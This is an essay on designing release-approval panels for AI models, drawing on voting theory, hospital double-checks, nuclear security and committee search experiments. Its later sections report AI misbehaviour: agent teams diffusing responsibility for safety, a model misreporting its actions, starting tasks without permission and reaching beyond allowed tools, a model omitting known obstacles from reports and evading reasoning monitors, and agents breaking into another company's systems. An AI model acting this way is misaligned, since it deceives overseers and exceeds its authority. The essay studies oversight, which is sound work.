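A lab's record should include candidates that never reached the panel. Otherwise the training team could run the panel's tests privately on twenty checkpoints and submit only the one that passed. Publishing the record would be harder. RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* reports that the FDA released about 200 rejection letters in 2025. The agency suspended the practice in April 2026 after a drug company petitioned against it, and later resumed, according to RSM's *Insights from FDA complete response letters*. Companies had complained that the letters could reveal confidential information. Labs would surely raise the same objection, but they could show the full record to an outside auditor.

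A stricter quota on return makes sense if the candidate is unchanged and new reviewers examine it with new evidence. The simplest method is to add the two votes together and require at least two more approvals than refusals, which is the earlier rule for a cost ratio of 20. A candidate that got two approvals out of five the first time then needs four out of five from the second panel, and one that got a single approval needs all five. A candidate that got no approvals the first time cannot pass with a second panel of five.

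Finally, the lab should explain why the candidate failed. The FDA lets a manufacturer disregard a bad result only if the manufacturer can identify an error in the test. Otherwise the failure counts in the final decision, although the manufacturer may still release the batch if a full investigation shows that the result was unrepresentative. In the agency's example of such a case, the first test gives 89.5 per cent, seven retests give about 99, and the production records show no problems. The investigation must also cover other batches that may have the same fault, even if the manufacturer has already rejected the first one.

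An explanation of the failure might identify the training data or reward that produced the behaviour. Before retesting, the lab should predict what else will change once it removes that cause. If the prediction holds on tests the training team hasn't seen, the panel has some reason to believe the lab has repaired the model. If the lab can't find the cause, the panel should count the original failure in full against the new version, however well it does on the old tests.

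## Keep each reviewer's check thorough and independent

So far, we have assumed that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on how many colleagues must also sign. But a thorough check can take days, and a reviewer who knows that others are examining the same checkpoint has less reason to do one. Economists call this free-riding, because each reviewer benefits from the others' work. As a result, requiring another sign-off can make a panel's decisions less safe.

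### How a third reviewer can make a panel worse

Suppose that 20 per cent of candidates are unsafe and that every reviewer on the panel must approve a release. A full check takes a reviewer nine hours, catches an unsafe candidate 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A reviewer who only skims the reports finds nothing and approves. Each reviewer would be willing to work 250 extra hours to prevent the release of an unsafe candidate.

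For someone who reviews alone, a full check prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × 250 = 45 hours, well above the nine hours it takes. On a panel, the check makes a difference only if every other reviewer misses the danger, so it is worth doing only if the chance of that is at least 9/45, or 20 per cent. If all reviewers behave alike, the outcome is stable when each does the full check just often enough that the others are indifferent about doing it. If y is the chance that one reviewer misses the danger and there are n reviewers, then yⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2, and the panel releases a share yⁿ of unsafe candidates.

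| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | Chance that each does the full check | Chance that each catches a danger | Unsafe candidates released | Total hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 89% | 80% | 4.0% | 16 |
| 3 | 61% | 55% | 8.9% | 17 |
| 5 | 37% | 33% | 13% | 17 |

Adding a third reviewer more than doubles the share of unsafe candidates that get through, and five reviewers do worse than one. With these numbers, a third reviewer does harm whenever a full check takes between about 2 and 45 hours. All three reviewers would always do the full check only if it took less than 27 minutes.

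Real reviewers also have professional pride and may fear blame, which would make them check more often than this. Those motives work best when somebody can tell afterwards who checked.

### Panel size and quota when evidence is costly

*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) studies committees of identical members who each put effort into gathering evidence and then vote. Each member's evidence benefits everyone, so members gather too little of it. A good voting rule must both motivate members to investigate and combine their findings. Persico proves that a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. This holds whatever the members' preferences and however much effort the information takes to gather.

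When all five reviewers must approve a release, one reviewer's work can change the decision only if the other four approve. If each of those four is right 90 per cent of the time, they all approve a safe candidate 66 per cent of the time. If each is right only 60 per cent of the time, that falls to 13 per cent, and the fifth reviewer can expect most of their work on safe candidates to change nothing.

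This seems to conflict with the earlier quota formula, which requires more approvals when reviewers are less accurate, because the formula treats accuracy as fixed. If accuracy depends on effort, a lab can't make up for weak reviewers by requiring them all to agree, and should first give them better tests or more time.

The effort of gathering evidence also limits how large a panel should be. In Condorcet's model, a majority becomes almost infallible as the group grows, but only because members' accuracy doesn't fall. In *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, Gerardi and Yariv (2004) let members talk before deciding and find that the best group size has an upper limit. More accurate information can make the best size larger or smaller. In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada let members become more accurate by putting in more effort, and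 let the organisation pay them for it. Even then, a small committee has the best chance of choosing correctly.

Disagreement among reviewers can make their checks more thorough. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2018) finds that under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. The ideal committee in that model requires unanimity. One member leans moderately towards one decision and casts the decisive vote, while all the others strongly favour the opposite decision and supply the information. A lab might approximate this by letting a moderately cautious reviewer decide after hearing from people who badly want the release. Those people would have a strong reason to investigate, but the lab would need to check that they also reported bad results.

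### Committing to a stricter standard

The economist Hao Li showed in 2001 that a committee can gain by committing to a stricter standard of evidence than it will later want to apply. The standard leads to some decisions that the members regret once they have seen the evidence, but it gives each of them more reason to gather evidence.

The three reviewers in the example can do something similar. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 20 hours of work to each reviewer. Under the original rule, each expects a net benefit of 6 hours. Suppose instead that the panel releases a candidate only if it has three clean reports, each with test logs showing that the reviewer did the full check. A reviewer who skims will block the release, so all three do the work. If their errors are independent, the share of unsafe candidates released falls from 8.9 to 0.1 per cent. Each reviewer's net benefit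 rises to about 7 hours, even after the extra work.

The rule is hard to keep. One clean report raises the odds of safety to 40 to 1, and these reviewers need only 12.5 to 1 to prefer release, so once the first clean report arrives, they will all want to waive the other two. If they expect a waiver, they will go back to leaving the work to each other. A lab that adopts such a rule should therefore give someone outside the panel the power to waive it.

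### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Australian researchers reviewed the evidence in 2020 and found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of those three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

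In the favourable study, researchers watched nurses in a Finnish hospital give 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower when two nurses checked. The other was a simulation in which researchers planted errors and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a drug that required a double check or one that didn't. In the double-check group, 33 per cent caught a wrong dose and all caught a wrong drug, compared with 9 per cent and 54 per cent in the other group. But the drug that required a double check was insulin, and nurses may simply be more careful with it.

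A larger study in a Sydney children's hospital shows how a required check can lose its value. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required two nurses to check independently, without either telling the other what to expect. They did so for only 1 per cent. For another 92.5 per cent they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other details such as the dose. Errors were about equally common with a double check (72 per 100 doses) and without one (71 per 100), and double checks showed no significant benefit after adjusting for differences between patients and nurses. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes.

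When the double check was optional, nurses did one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Less experienced nurses asked for a second check more often, perhaps because they were unsure. The nurses weren't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better, but people may well check more carefully when somebody has a real question.

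The nurses had understandable reasons for cutting corners. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, a missing second nurse and a belief that the check was unnecessary made nurses less likely to follow the rule. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, a nurse defended skipping the full process for a repeated dose by saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A reviewer could easily reason the same way when a monthly checkpoint has nearly the same test results as the last one.

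The evidence is too weak to show that double checks are useless. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks that hospitals use judiciously. Zhao and colleagues also recommend reserving them for higher-risk situations. However, in *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked everything. This pattern is hard to interpret because units with no double check didn't differ significantly from those that checked everything, and the units reported their own errors.

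### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argued that extra guards could reduce security in three ways. A single cause can defeat several protections, which is called common-mode error; for example, each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to respond, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

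All three could happen on a release panel. Each added reviewer could leak the held-out tests to the training team or leave the checking to colleagues. If the training team thinks a larger panel will catch any problem, it may also submit riskier candidates. If that raised the share of unsafe candidates from 20 to 30 per cent, the panel would have to cut its error rate on unsafe candidates by a third to keep the number of unsafe releases from rising.

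Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Matthew Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added other possible problems, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards suggested that some of these problems had appeared at American plants. But Bunn pointed out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding guards could still help substantially. Likewise, the example with three reviewers shows that an extra sign-off can do harm, but a lab has to measure how its own reviewers behave to know whether it does.

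### Teams of AI reviewers

Adding AI reviewers, which don't get bored or worry about their workload, may not avoid these problems. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that AI agents can also leave responsibility to each other. The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders on the same programming jobs, with every agent running the same Claude model. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

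With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Each coder was assigned a module to write, and nobody was assigned to check the whole program.

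Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding review didn't reliably help, whether it was done by dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager, and with or without instructions to focus on the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, worked much better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points across the models, about as much as using a single agent did. A written safety specification added further protection, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test more.

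The results were less clear on a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and shared responsibility explained less of the difference. In a third experiment, on consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised one model's team above the single agent's ethics score. All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were building things rather than voting on a release. Still, a lab that uses several AI reviewers should make one of them responsible for judging whether the whole checkpoint is safe, and let it run any test.

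### Signing in turn or at the same time

When reviewers sign one after another, the later ones can see how their colleagues voted, but this doesn't have to improve the decision or lead them to copy the earlier votes. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, prove that when voters are alike, any equilibrium of simultaneous voting in which they all use the same strategy, based on their own evidence, is also an equilibrium when they vote one after another in any order.

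This is because strategic reviewers already vote as if their own vote were pivotal. When four of five reviewers must approve, each one assumes that the others have cast three approvals and one refusal, and seeing who cast which vote adds nothing if those colleagues are alike. The result is even stronger under unanimity, where a vote is pivotal only if everyone else approves. Essentially all the equilibria are then the same in every voting order, even if the reviewers differ in skill or priorities.

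Dekel and Piccione also show that later voters may seem to follow earlier ones without copying anyone. With the five reviewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, a unanimity rule and a cost ratio of 20, the best equilibrium has three reviewers voting on their evidence and two always approving. The panel then works like the earlier 3-of-3 panel. Two of the five signatures carry no information, yet the panel makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than if all five reviewers sometimes ignored their evidence. A lab that wants all five reviewers to vote on their evidence should require fewer than five approvals.

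The order of votes can matter in less simple cases. If some reviewers are better informed than others, it helps to know who has approved. Dekel and Piccione find that the best-informed reviewers should vote first when reviewers share a goal, have simple good-or-bad evidence and can be ranked by how well informed they are. But they note that other examples favour a different order, and that Ottaviani and Sørensen found the reverse order best for experts who care about appearing well informed. Voting in sequence can also help when evidence comes in three grades instead of two, because an early vote can reveal the worst grade. The equivalence may fail with more than two options, such as when a panel can also choose a restricted release.

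These results assume that each reviewer gathers a fixed amount of evidence, but the order of review can change how much they gather. The two reviewers in the first example let 4 per cent of unsafe candidates through. If the second reviewer sees only the first one's signature, the figure falls to 3.3 per cent, because the second doesn't spend time on candidates that the first has refused. But if the second can also see how much testing the first has done, the first will skim, knowing that the second will then have to do the full check alone, and 10 per cent of unsafe candidates will get through.

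### Rules that keep reviewers checking

Each reviewer should have some evidence that the others haven't seen. Repeating every expensive test would be wasteful, but each reviewer could choose and run at least one of their own. For shared tests, reviewers should get the raw results before anyone's summary, so that the summary doesn't influence how they interpret the results.

Reviewers should also write down their reasons before any discussion and all submit them at the same time. A useful note would list the tests the reviewer ran, the most worrying result, and what result would have made them refuse to sign off. If reviewers have to sign off in turn, the most senior could go last, since Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. This may lose the benefit of hearing from the best-informed reviewer first, but sealed notes would avoid that trade-off.

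Every major risk should have a named owner with the authority to order more tests. Suppose the three reviewers in the example divide the risks equally, and each share takes three hours to check. Each owner will check their share because nobody else is covering it. The panel then releases 10 per cent of unsafe candidates after a total of nine hours' work, compared with 8.9 per cent after 17 hours when everyone was responsible for everything. Naming owners therefore saves almost half the work but doesn't by itself make the panel safer. Two full checks of every risk would take 18 hours and let only 1 per cent through, but the lab has to make sure that the second check happens.

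A lab can test how thoroughly reviewers check by planting faults in the material they receive, such as a test log with a dangerous answer marked as safe. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital simulation that tested nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors this way. They correctly handled a median of six out of eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. While 95 per cent drew up the correct volume, 55 per cent noticed a documented allergy. A lab should vary the faults it plants, because a reviewer may be good at finding one kind and miss another.

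Ten planted faults are enough to reveal a large difference in reviewers' attention. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of faults will find at least eight of the ten 93 per cent of the time, while one who catches 55 per cent will do so only 10 per cent of the time. Planted faults also give reviewers a reason to check thoroughly. In the example, if the first reviewer always does the full check, the second gains protection worth only 4.5 hours of work by spending nine. If one review in five contains a planted fault, the second will also do the full check, provided that missing the fault is as unpleasant as 25 hours of extra work. Someone outside the panel should keep a list of the planted faults and remove them before the vote, so that the panel doesn't refuse a safe checkpoint because of one.

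## Check the theory against experiments with committees

The theory's advice on quotas assumes that reviewers can predict how their colleagues will vote and then vote in the way that suits themselves best, which real people may not manage. Since 2010, economists have tested the theory by paying students to search in groups of three. A group stops too early if it accepts an option sooner than in the theory's equilibrium, and too late if it searches for longer.

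### How long groups of three search

In *An Experimental Test of a Committee Search Model* (Hizen, Kawata and Sasaki, 2012), 60 undergraduates at Hokkaido University played eight search games. In each round, a computer drew a value between 0 and 3,000, and the player took it or asked for another. After each refusal, the game had a 5 per cent chance of ending, in which case the player received the value they had just refused.

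The students played the first and last games alone. For each of the other six, the computer put them in new groups of three. A group needed one, two or three votes to stop. In half of these games all members received the same value, and in the other half each received a different one. Students earned 1,000 yen plus one yen per point from a single game chosen at random, so most could expect 2,500 to 3,000 yen for 90 minutes. The predictions below come from solving the equations in the paper.

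| Who decides | Members' values | Predicted rounds | Observed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, first game | – | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| One person, last game | – | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 1 of 3 | Same | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 of 3 | Same | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 of 3 | Same | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 of 3 | Different | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 of 3 | Different | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 of 3 | Different | 10.9 | 11.7 |

When members had different values, the groups searched for almost exactly as long as the theory predicts, and requiring a third vote made the search four times as long. When members had the same value, the groups stopped too early under every quota, although in theory they should search for as long as one person would, whatever the quota. Some members were more easily satisfied than others, and when only one of the three votes was required, the first member to vote to stop ended the search.

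The theory also predicts that people accept less in a committee than they would alone. In equilibrium, a lone player holds out for about 2,450 points, while a member with different values from the others holds out for 1,620 under 1 of 3, 1,970 under 2 of 3 and 1,940 under unanimity. Hizen and colleagues found that, for the same draw, these members were 12 to 16 percentage points more likely to vote to stop than lone players. But members who shared a value were also 6 to 12 points more likely to vote to stop, although their interests didn't conflict. Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves 7 points under 1 of 3, 6 under 2 of 3 and almost nothing under unanimity.

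So people did settle for less in committees, but the fear of being outvoted or vetoed explains only part of it. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they use 60 observations per game although there were only 20 groups. A version with a limit of 20 rounds gave similar results.

### When one member controls the vote

On a release panel, everyone may know in advance who is keenest to release. Inukai, Kawata and Sasaki (2017), in *Committee Search with Ex-ante Heterogeneous Agents*, studied this case with 135 students at Osaka University, who each played 30 games. Each round offered the group one draw between 0 and 1,000 points. If the group accepted it, every member received the draw plus a fixed personal amount of −500, 500 or 1,500 points. After each refusal, there was a 3 per cent chance that the game would end and everyone would get 500 points.

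The member with the largest bonus has the most to lose if the game ends, so they should accept the lowest draws. This member controls the outcome if one vote is enough. The member with the middle bonus controls it if two of three votes are needed, and the member with the smallest bonus controls it if the vote must be unanimous. In theory, whoever controls the outcome should vote as if alone, and the other two should become less demanding.

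In fact, all three became less demanding. Inukai and colleagues compared mixed groups with groups whose members all had the same bonus. For the same draw, the controlling member in a mixed group was 26 percentage points more likely to accept under 1 of 3, 21 points under 2 of 3 and 8 points under unanimity. These members' unadjusted average waits before accepting don't differ significantly, so the result depends on adjusting statistically for the draws they saw. Still, it fits the Hokkaido finding that people become more lenient in a group even when, in theory, they have no reason to.

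The students with a bonus of −500 should have refused every draw, even when playing alone, because accepting could never earn them more than 1,000 − 500 = 500 points, which they would get anyway when the game ended. Yet in the solo games where they accepted a draw, they took only about five rounds on average to do so. They may have misunderstood the rules, or found it tedious to click through the 33 rounds that an average game would otherwise last. This also spoils the test of unanimity, because the controlling member should never have accepted a draw.

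A misuse lead who thinks releasing any current candidate would be worse than releasing nothing is in a similar position. The students gave up at most a few hundred yen, so the experiment doesn't show that a safety reviewer would give in on something serious. But the theory assumes that someone with a veto and nothing to gain will refuse forever, and these students eventually gave in.

Some players also seem to have cared about their colleagues' earnings, which the theory leaves out. In mixed groups, women with the largest bonus held out for higher draws than men with the same bonus, which would help the members with smaller bonuses. Only 34 of the students were women, so this result needs repeating.

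### Identical and unrelated interests

The largest of these studies, *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* (Mak, Seale and colleagues, 2018), reports three experiments based on the secretary problem. Players saw up to 40 options and knew only how each ranked against the earlier ones. If they refused the first 39, they had to take the last. A player earned 30 points minus the chosen option's rank among all 40, where 1 is the best, so the ten worst options lost them points.

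In the first experiment, 144 students formed 48 committees whose members ranked the options in unrelated ways. In the second, 126 students formed 42 committees whose members all had the same ranking. Each committee used one quota throughout and played 30 games. In the third experiment, 30 students played 50 games alone.

| Members' rankings | Quota | Options seen: predicted | Options seen: observed | Average rank: predicted | Average rank: observed |
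|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 of 3 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| Unrelated | 2 of 3 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| Unrelated | 3 of 3 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 10.9 | 13.2 |
| Identical | 1 of 3 | 22.1 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 13.0 |
| Identical | 2 of 3 | 22.1 | 14.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Identical | 3 of 3 | 22.1 | 23.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| One person | – | 22.1 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 |

Committees with unrelated rankings tended to stop too late under the 1 of 3 and 2 of 3 rules, and too early under unanimity. According to the online appendix to *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees*, they stopped too late in an average of 22 of 30 games under 1 of 3 and 17 under 2 of 3. Under unanimity, they stopped too early in an average of 13 games and too late in 7.

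Searching for too long is consistent with the prediction that committee members settle for less. Under 1 of 3, members are extremely lenient in equilibrium, because each wants to accept a decent option before a colleague picks a worse one. If all three had been as demanding as a lone searcher should be, they would have seen 15.8 options on average. They saw 4.9, so they lowered their standards, but by less than the theory predicts. They got a better average rank as a result, 18.1 instead of 19.4, because each member benefited when the others didn't rush.

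Mak and colleagues suggest that unanimity makes conflict more obvious. Members' votes differed from the committee's decision 32 per cent of the time under unanimity, compared with 15 or 16 per cent under the other quotas. Members who repeatedly faced vetoes may have become too eager to compromise, while the others didn't compromise enough. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

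Committees whose members ranked the options identically stopped searching too early under the 1 of 3 and 2 of 3 rules. Under unanimity, they searched for about as long as predicted on average, but they still ended up with worse options than they should have because they stopped at the wrong moments.

### Why committees did no better than individuals

Committees of three people with the same ranking did much worse than individuals when they needed only one vote, with an average rank of 13.0 against 6.4, even though they faced exactly the same problem. Committees that needed two votes did about as well as individuals. Those that needed a unanimous vote averaged 4.8, but their advantage over individuals was not statistically significant.

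Individual committee members made worse decisions than people playing alone, who followed the best strategy 96 per cent of the time. Members with identical rankings followed it 83 to 89 per cent of the time. Nearly all the members' mistakes were accepting an option they should have refused. Mak and colleagues suspect that members thought less carefully because they relied on each other, much like reviewers who leave the checking to colleagues.

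Pay may also explain some of the difference. For a committee member, an option one rank better was worth 20 cents more, but only five of the 30 games counted toward pay, so the expected gain was about 3 cents. For the individuals, one rank was worth a dollar and five of the 50 games counted, so the expected gain was 10 cents. The individuals therefore had about three times the financial incentive to concentrate.

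A high quota makes up for careless approvals. Suppose each member of a three-person committee wrongly accepts a poor option 12 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent. The committee then accepts a given poor option 32 per cent of the time if one vote is enough, 4 per cent if two are needed and 0.2 per cent if all three are needed. If it sees 20 poor options in a row, its chance of accepting at least one is almost 100 per cent with a quota of one, 56 per cent with two and 3 per cent with three. This is probably why only the unanimous committees searched for long enough, although their members were no more careful than those of other committees.

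The same reasoning applies to a release panel whose members share a goal but sometimes approve too quickly, unless they all rely on the same flawed report.

### Whether unanimity suits patient panels

Unanimity gave the best average rank in both committee experiments, but it was also the slowest rule. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests in a summary that requiring unanimity might be the best way to limit the shortcomings of committee decisions. It also warns that companies that search slowly can lose good job candidates to faster ones.

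The players lost nothing but time by waiting, so these were very patient committees, for which the theory recommends unanimity. A less patient lab might not benefit from it. If a rank of r out of 40 is worth 1 − r/41, the committees with unrelated rankings got 0.63 on average under 2 of 3 and 0.68 under unanimity, but unanimity took ten more options. At a discount factor below about 0.993 per option, the delay would have outweighed the gain. The theory's threshold for three reviewers with evenly spread values was 0.991, which is surprisingly close given that the two games have different rules. This estimate doesn't account for the fact that players who lost something by waiting would also have voted differently.

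Hizen and colleagues don't report what groups earned under each quota, so we can't tell from their experiment which quota is best. In equilibrium, members with different values expect almost as many points under a 2-of-3 quota as under unanimity, but unanimity takes more than three times as long.

Two features of the 40-option game also favour unanimity. First, a committee that refuses everything still gets the last option, so deadlock can't leave it with nothing. Second, the game has many options. A lab with one candidate a month would need more than three years to see 40, and unanimity looked much worse in the earlier example with only three candidates before the deadline.

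The case for unanimity also weakens as committees grow. With 40 options and no correlation between members' rankings, the best quota in equilibrium is 4 of 5 members or 6 of 9, according to the appendix to *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees*. With a correlation of two thirds, it rises to 5 of 5 or 8 of 9. These are calculations, since none of the three studies tested a committee larger than three. They are consistent with the earlier finding that vetoes do less harm when reviewers tend to agree.

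### Groups that pay for evidence

In all of these experiments, players learned what an option was worth to them, or how it ranked, at no cost, whereas release reviewers have to test a checkpoint first. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) studied people who gathered costly evidence over time and decided when they had enough. Groups that used majority rule decided faster and less accurately, and members were better off under unanimity. This fits Zhou's theory that groups learn less when it is easier to stop testing. It also suggests that a lab should be cautious about letting a bare majority end the tests, even if a majority is enough to approve the release.

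An earlier version of the study, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2021), also looked at people who had to decide in advance how much evidence to buy, and found that they bought too much. Gathering evidence step by step gave better results overall, particularly under unanimity. A panel that can order more tests after seeing the first results may therefore do better than one that chooses all its tests in advance, as long as it decides beforehand how strong the evidence must be.

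People seem to accept weaker evidence as time passes. Reshidi and colleagues found that average accuracy was close to the theory's prediction, but that decisions were less accurate the longer people took. Results from the search experiments seem mixed. With each round, players at Hokkaido became slightly more willing to accept the same draw, by 0.4 percentage points, while lone players at Osaka became less willing.

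The disagreement may arise because demanding people search for longest. They make up a larger share of the players in later rounds, so players seem to grow stricter on average even if no individual does. Inukai and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own result. The Hokkaido increase appears only when the analysis accounts for each player's general tendency to accept, which supports the view that individual players become more lenient. A panel that has refused several checkpoints should check its next approval against a standard it wrote down at the start.

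Few of these experiments provide evidence about communication. *Sequential search by groups with rank-dependent payoffs* (Mak, Rapoport and Seale, 2014), an earlier study of two-person committees, found that pairs generally searched for too long, but less so when they knew each other's preferences. Sharing preferences is much less than a real discussion, but the result suggests that reviewers should tell each other what they would accept.

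### From students to release panels

The participants were mostly undergraduates playing for small sums. Low stakes probably encourage people to stop early, since another round takes effort and earns only a few cents on average. Reviewers have stronger reasons to be careful, but each of their rounds takes days of work instead of a few seconds, so they may be just as tempted to stop early.

The evidence that practice corrects these mistakes is mixed. At Hokkaido, lone players searched for longer in the last game than in the first, and came closer to the prediction. But Mak and colleagues found no significant improvement over 30 or 50 games, although the players saw each result immediately. A release panel makes only a few decisions a year and may not learn for months whether one was right, so it shouldn't count on experience to correct its habits.

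The options differed from checkpoints as well. In Hokkaido and Osaka, players knew exactly how likely each value was. The game with 40 options was more realistic in this respect, because players knew only how the current option compared with earlier ones. In all three studies, each option was unrelated to the last, and players couldn't return to one they had refused. Successive checkpoints, by contrast, share faults and often improve, and the lab can keep the old ones and go back to an earlier one.

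The most important difference is that nobody outside the group could get hurt in the experiments. The worst possible outcome was a smaller payment, so the experiments measure how well a rule serves the committee's own members. Unanimity might look even better if it prevented even one disaster, or worse if the old model were dangerous and the panel couldn't agree to replace it. We can't learn from these students' choices how people weigh a small chance of a catastrophe against a profitable launch.

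The students voted privately, and their groupmates never learned who had held up the search. A reviewer whose name is on the record faces career pressure, which could lead them to refuse more often, for fear of blame after an accident, or to approve more often, because the CEO wants to launch. If everyone on the panel works for the same CEO, their votes will also be less independent than the students' were, so a high quota will catch fewer mistakes.

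The comparisons between quotas are therefore a better guide than the absolute numbers. A lab can reasonably expect that a third required signature will lengthen the search a lot when priorities differ, and that a single approval gives poor protection against haste. The lab has to measure for itself whether a particular panel is too lenient or too strict.

A lab could test the theory with its own reviewers and old checkpoints. Someone outside the panel would show the reviewers the original test reports one at a time, with the names removed, and ask them to approve each checkpoint or wait for the next one. The lab could then apply every quota of sign-offs to the recorded votes, see which checkpoint each quota would have released, and compare the results with what it later learned about those models. Reviewers vote differently when they know the quota, so the lab should then repeat the exercise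 with other checkpoints and announce the quota first.

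## Compare the rule with releases that labs approved or refused

In autumn 2026, OpenAI approved one version of its Astra model, refused the next and approved the one after that, within eleven weeks. This series of decisions is the closest publicly known match to the search problem. Unlike the students in the experiments, OpenAI also had to worry about launch dates, rivals and the public.

### Three versions of Astra

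OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Much of the safety case compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) better than Sol. But it was harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating there.

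On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes misreported which actions it had taken, began tasks without asking permission, and tried to reach outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

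GPT-6.1 Astra improved on earlier models by giving up less easily, which brought the trade-off that Jain mentioned. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle finishes more work, but sometimes the obstacle is a limit that somebody set on purpose.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The table compares it with GPT-6 Astra, using the company's launch post (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and the passages of its safety documentation that Mowshowitz quotes.

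| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Similar |

| Leaving known obstacles out of its reports | More often |
| Signs of recognising a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Multistep professional work | 5.2 points higher, at under a third of the cost |
| Scientific work at a computer terminal | 9 points higher, at under a third of the cost |

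The omitted obstacles turned up in two tests. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* gives an example in which the file the model had to edit was missing. OpenAI reduced the problem by adding instructions to Codex, its coding tool. It also found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses.

OpenAI approved GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter release terms. It was the company's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and planned to let only a small, separately approved group use a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

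### Who refused GPT-6.1 Astra, and what became of it

No public account names the person who made the decision. Beaumont writes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome to the press. Under OpenAI's rules, the CEO or someone the CEO designates has the final say, so formally a single missing approval was enough to stop the release. There is no public record of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended for GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2, or of whether the board's committee reviewed either case.

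It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed threshold or was held back on somebody's judgement. OpenAI did have alignment thresholds. It tightened them and paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that go to users, which suggests that the bar for employees is lower. If so, a model could fail the public standard and stay in use inside the company. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

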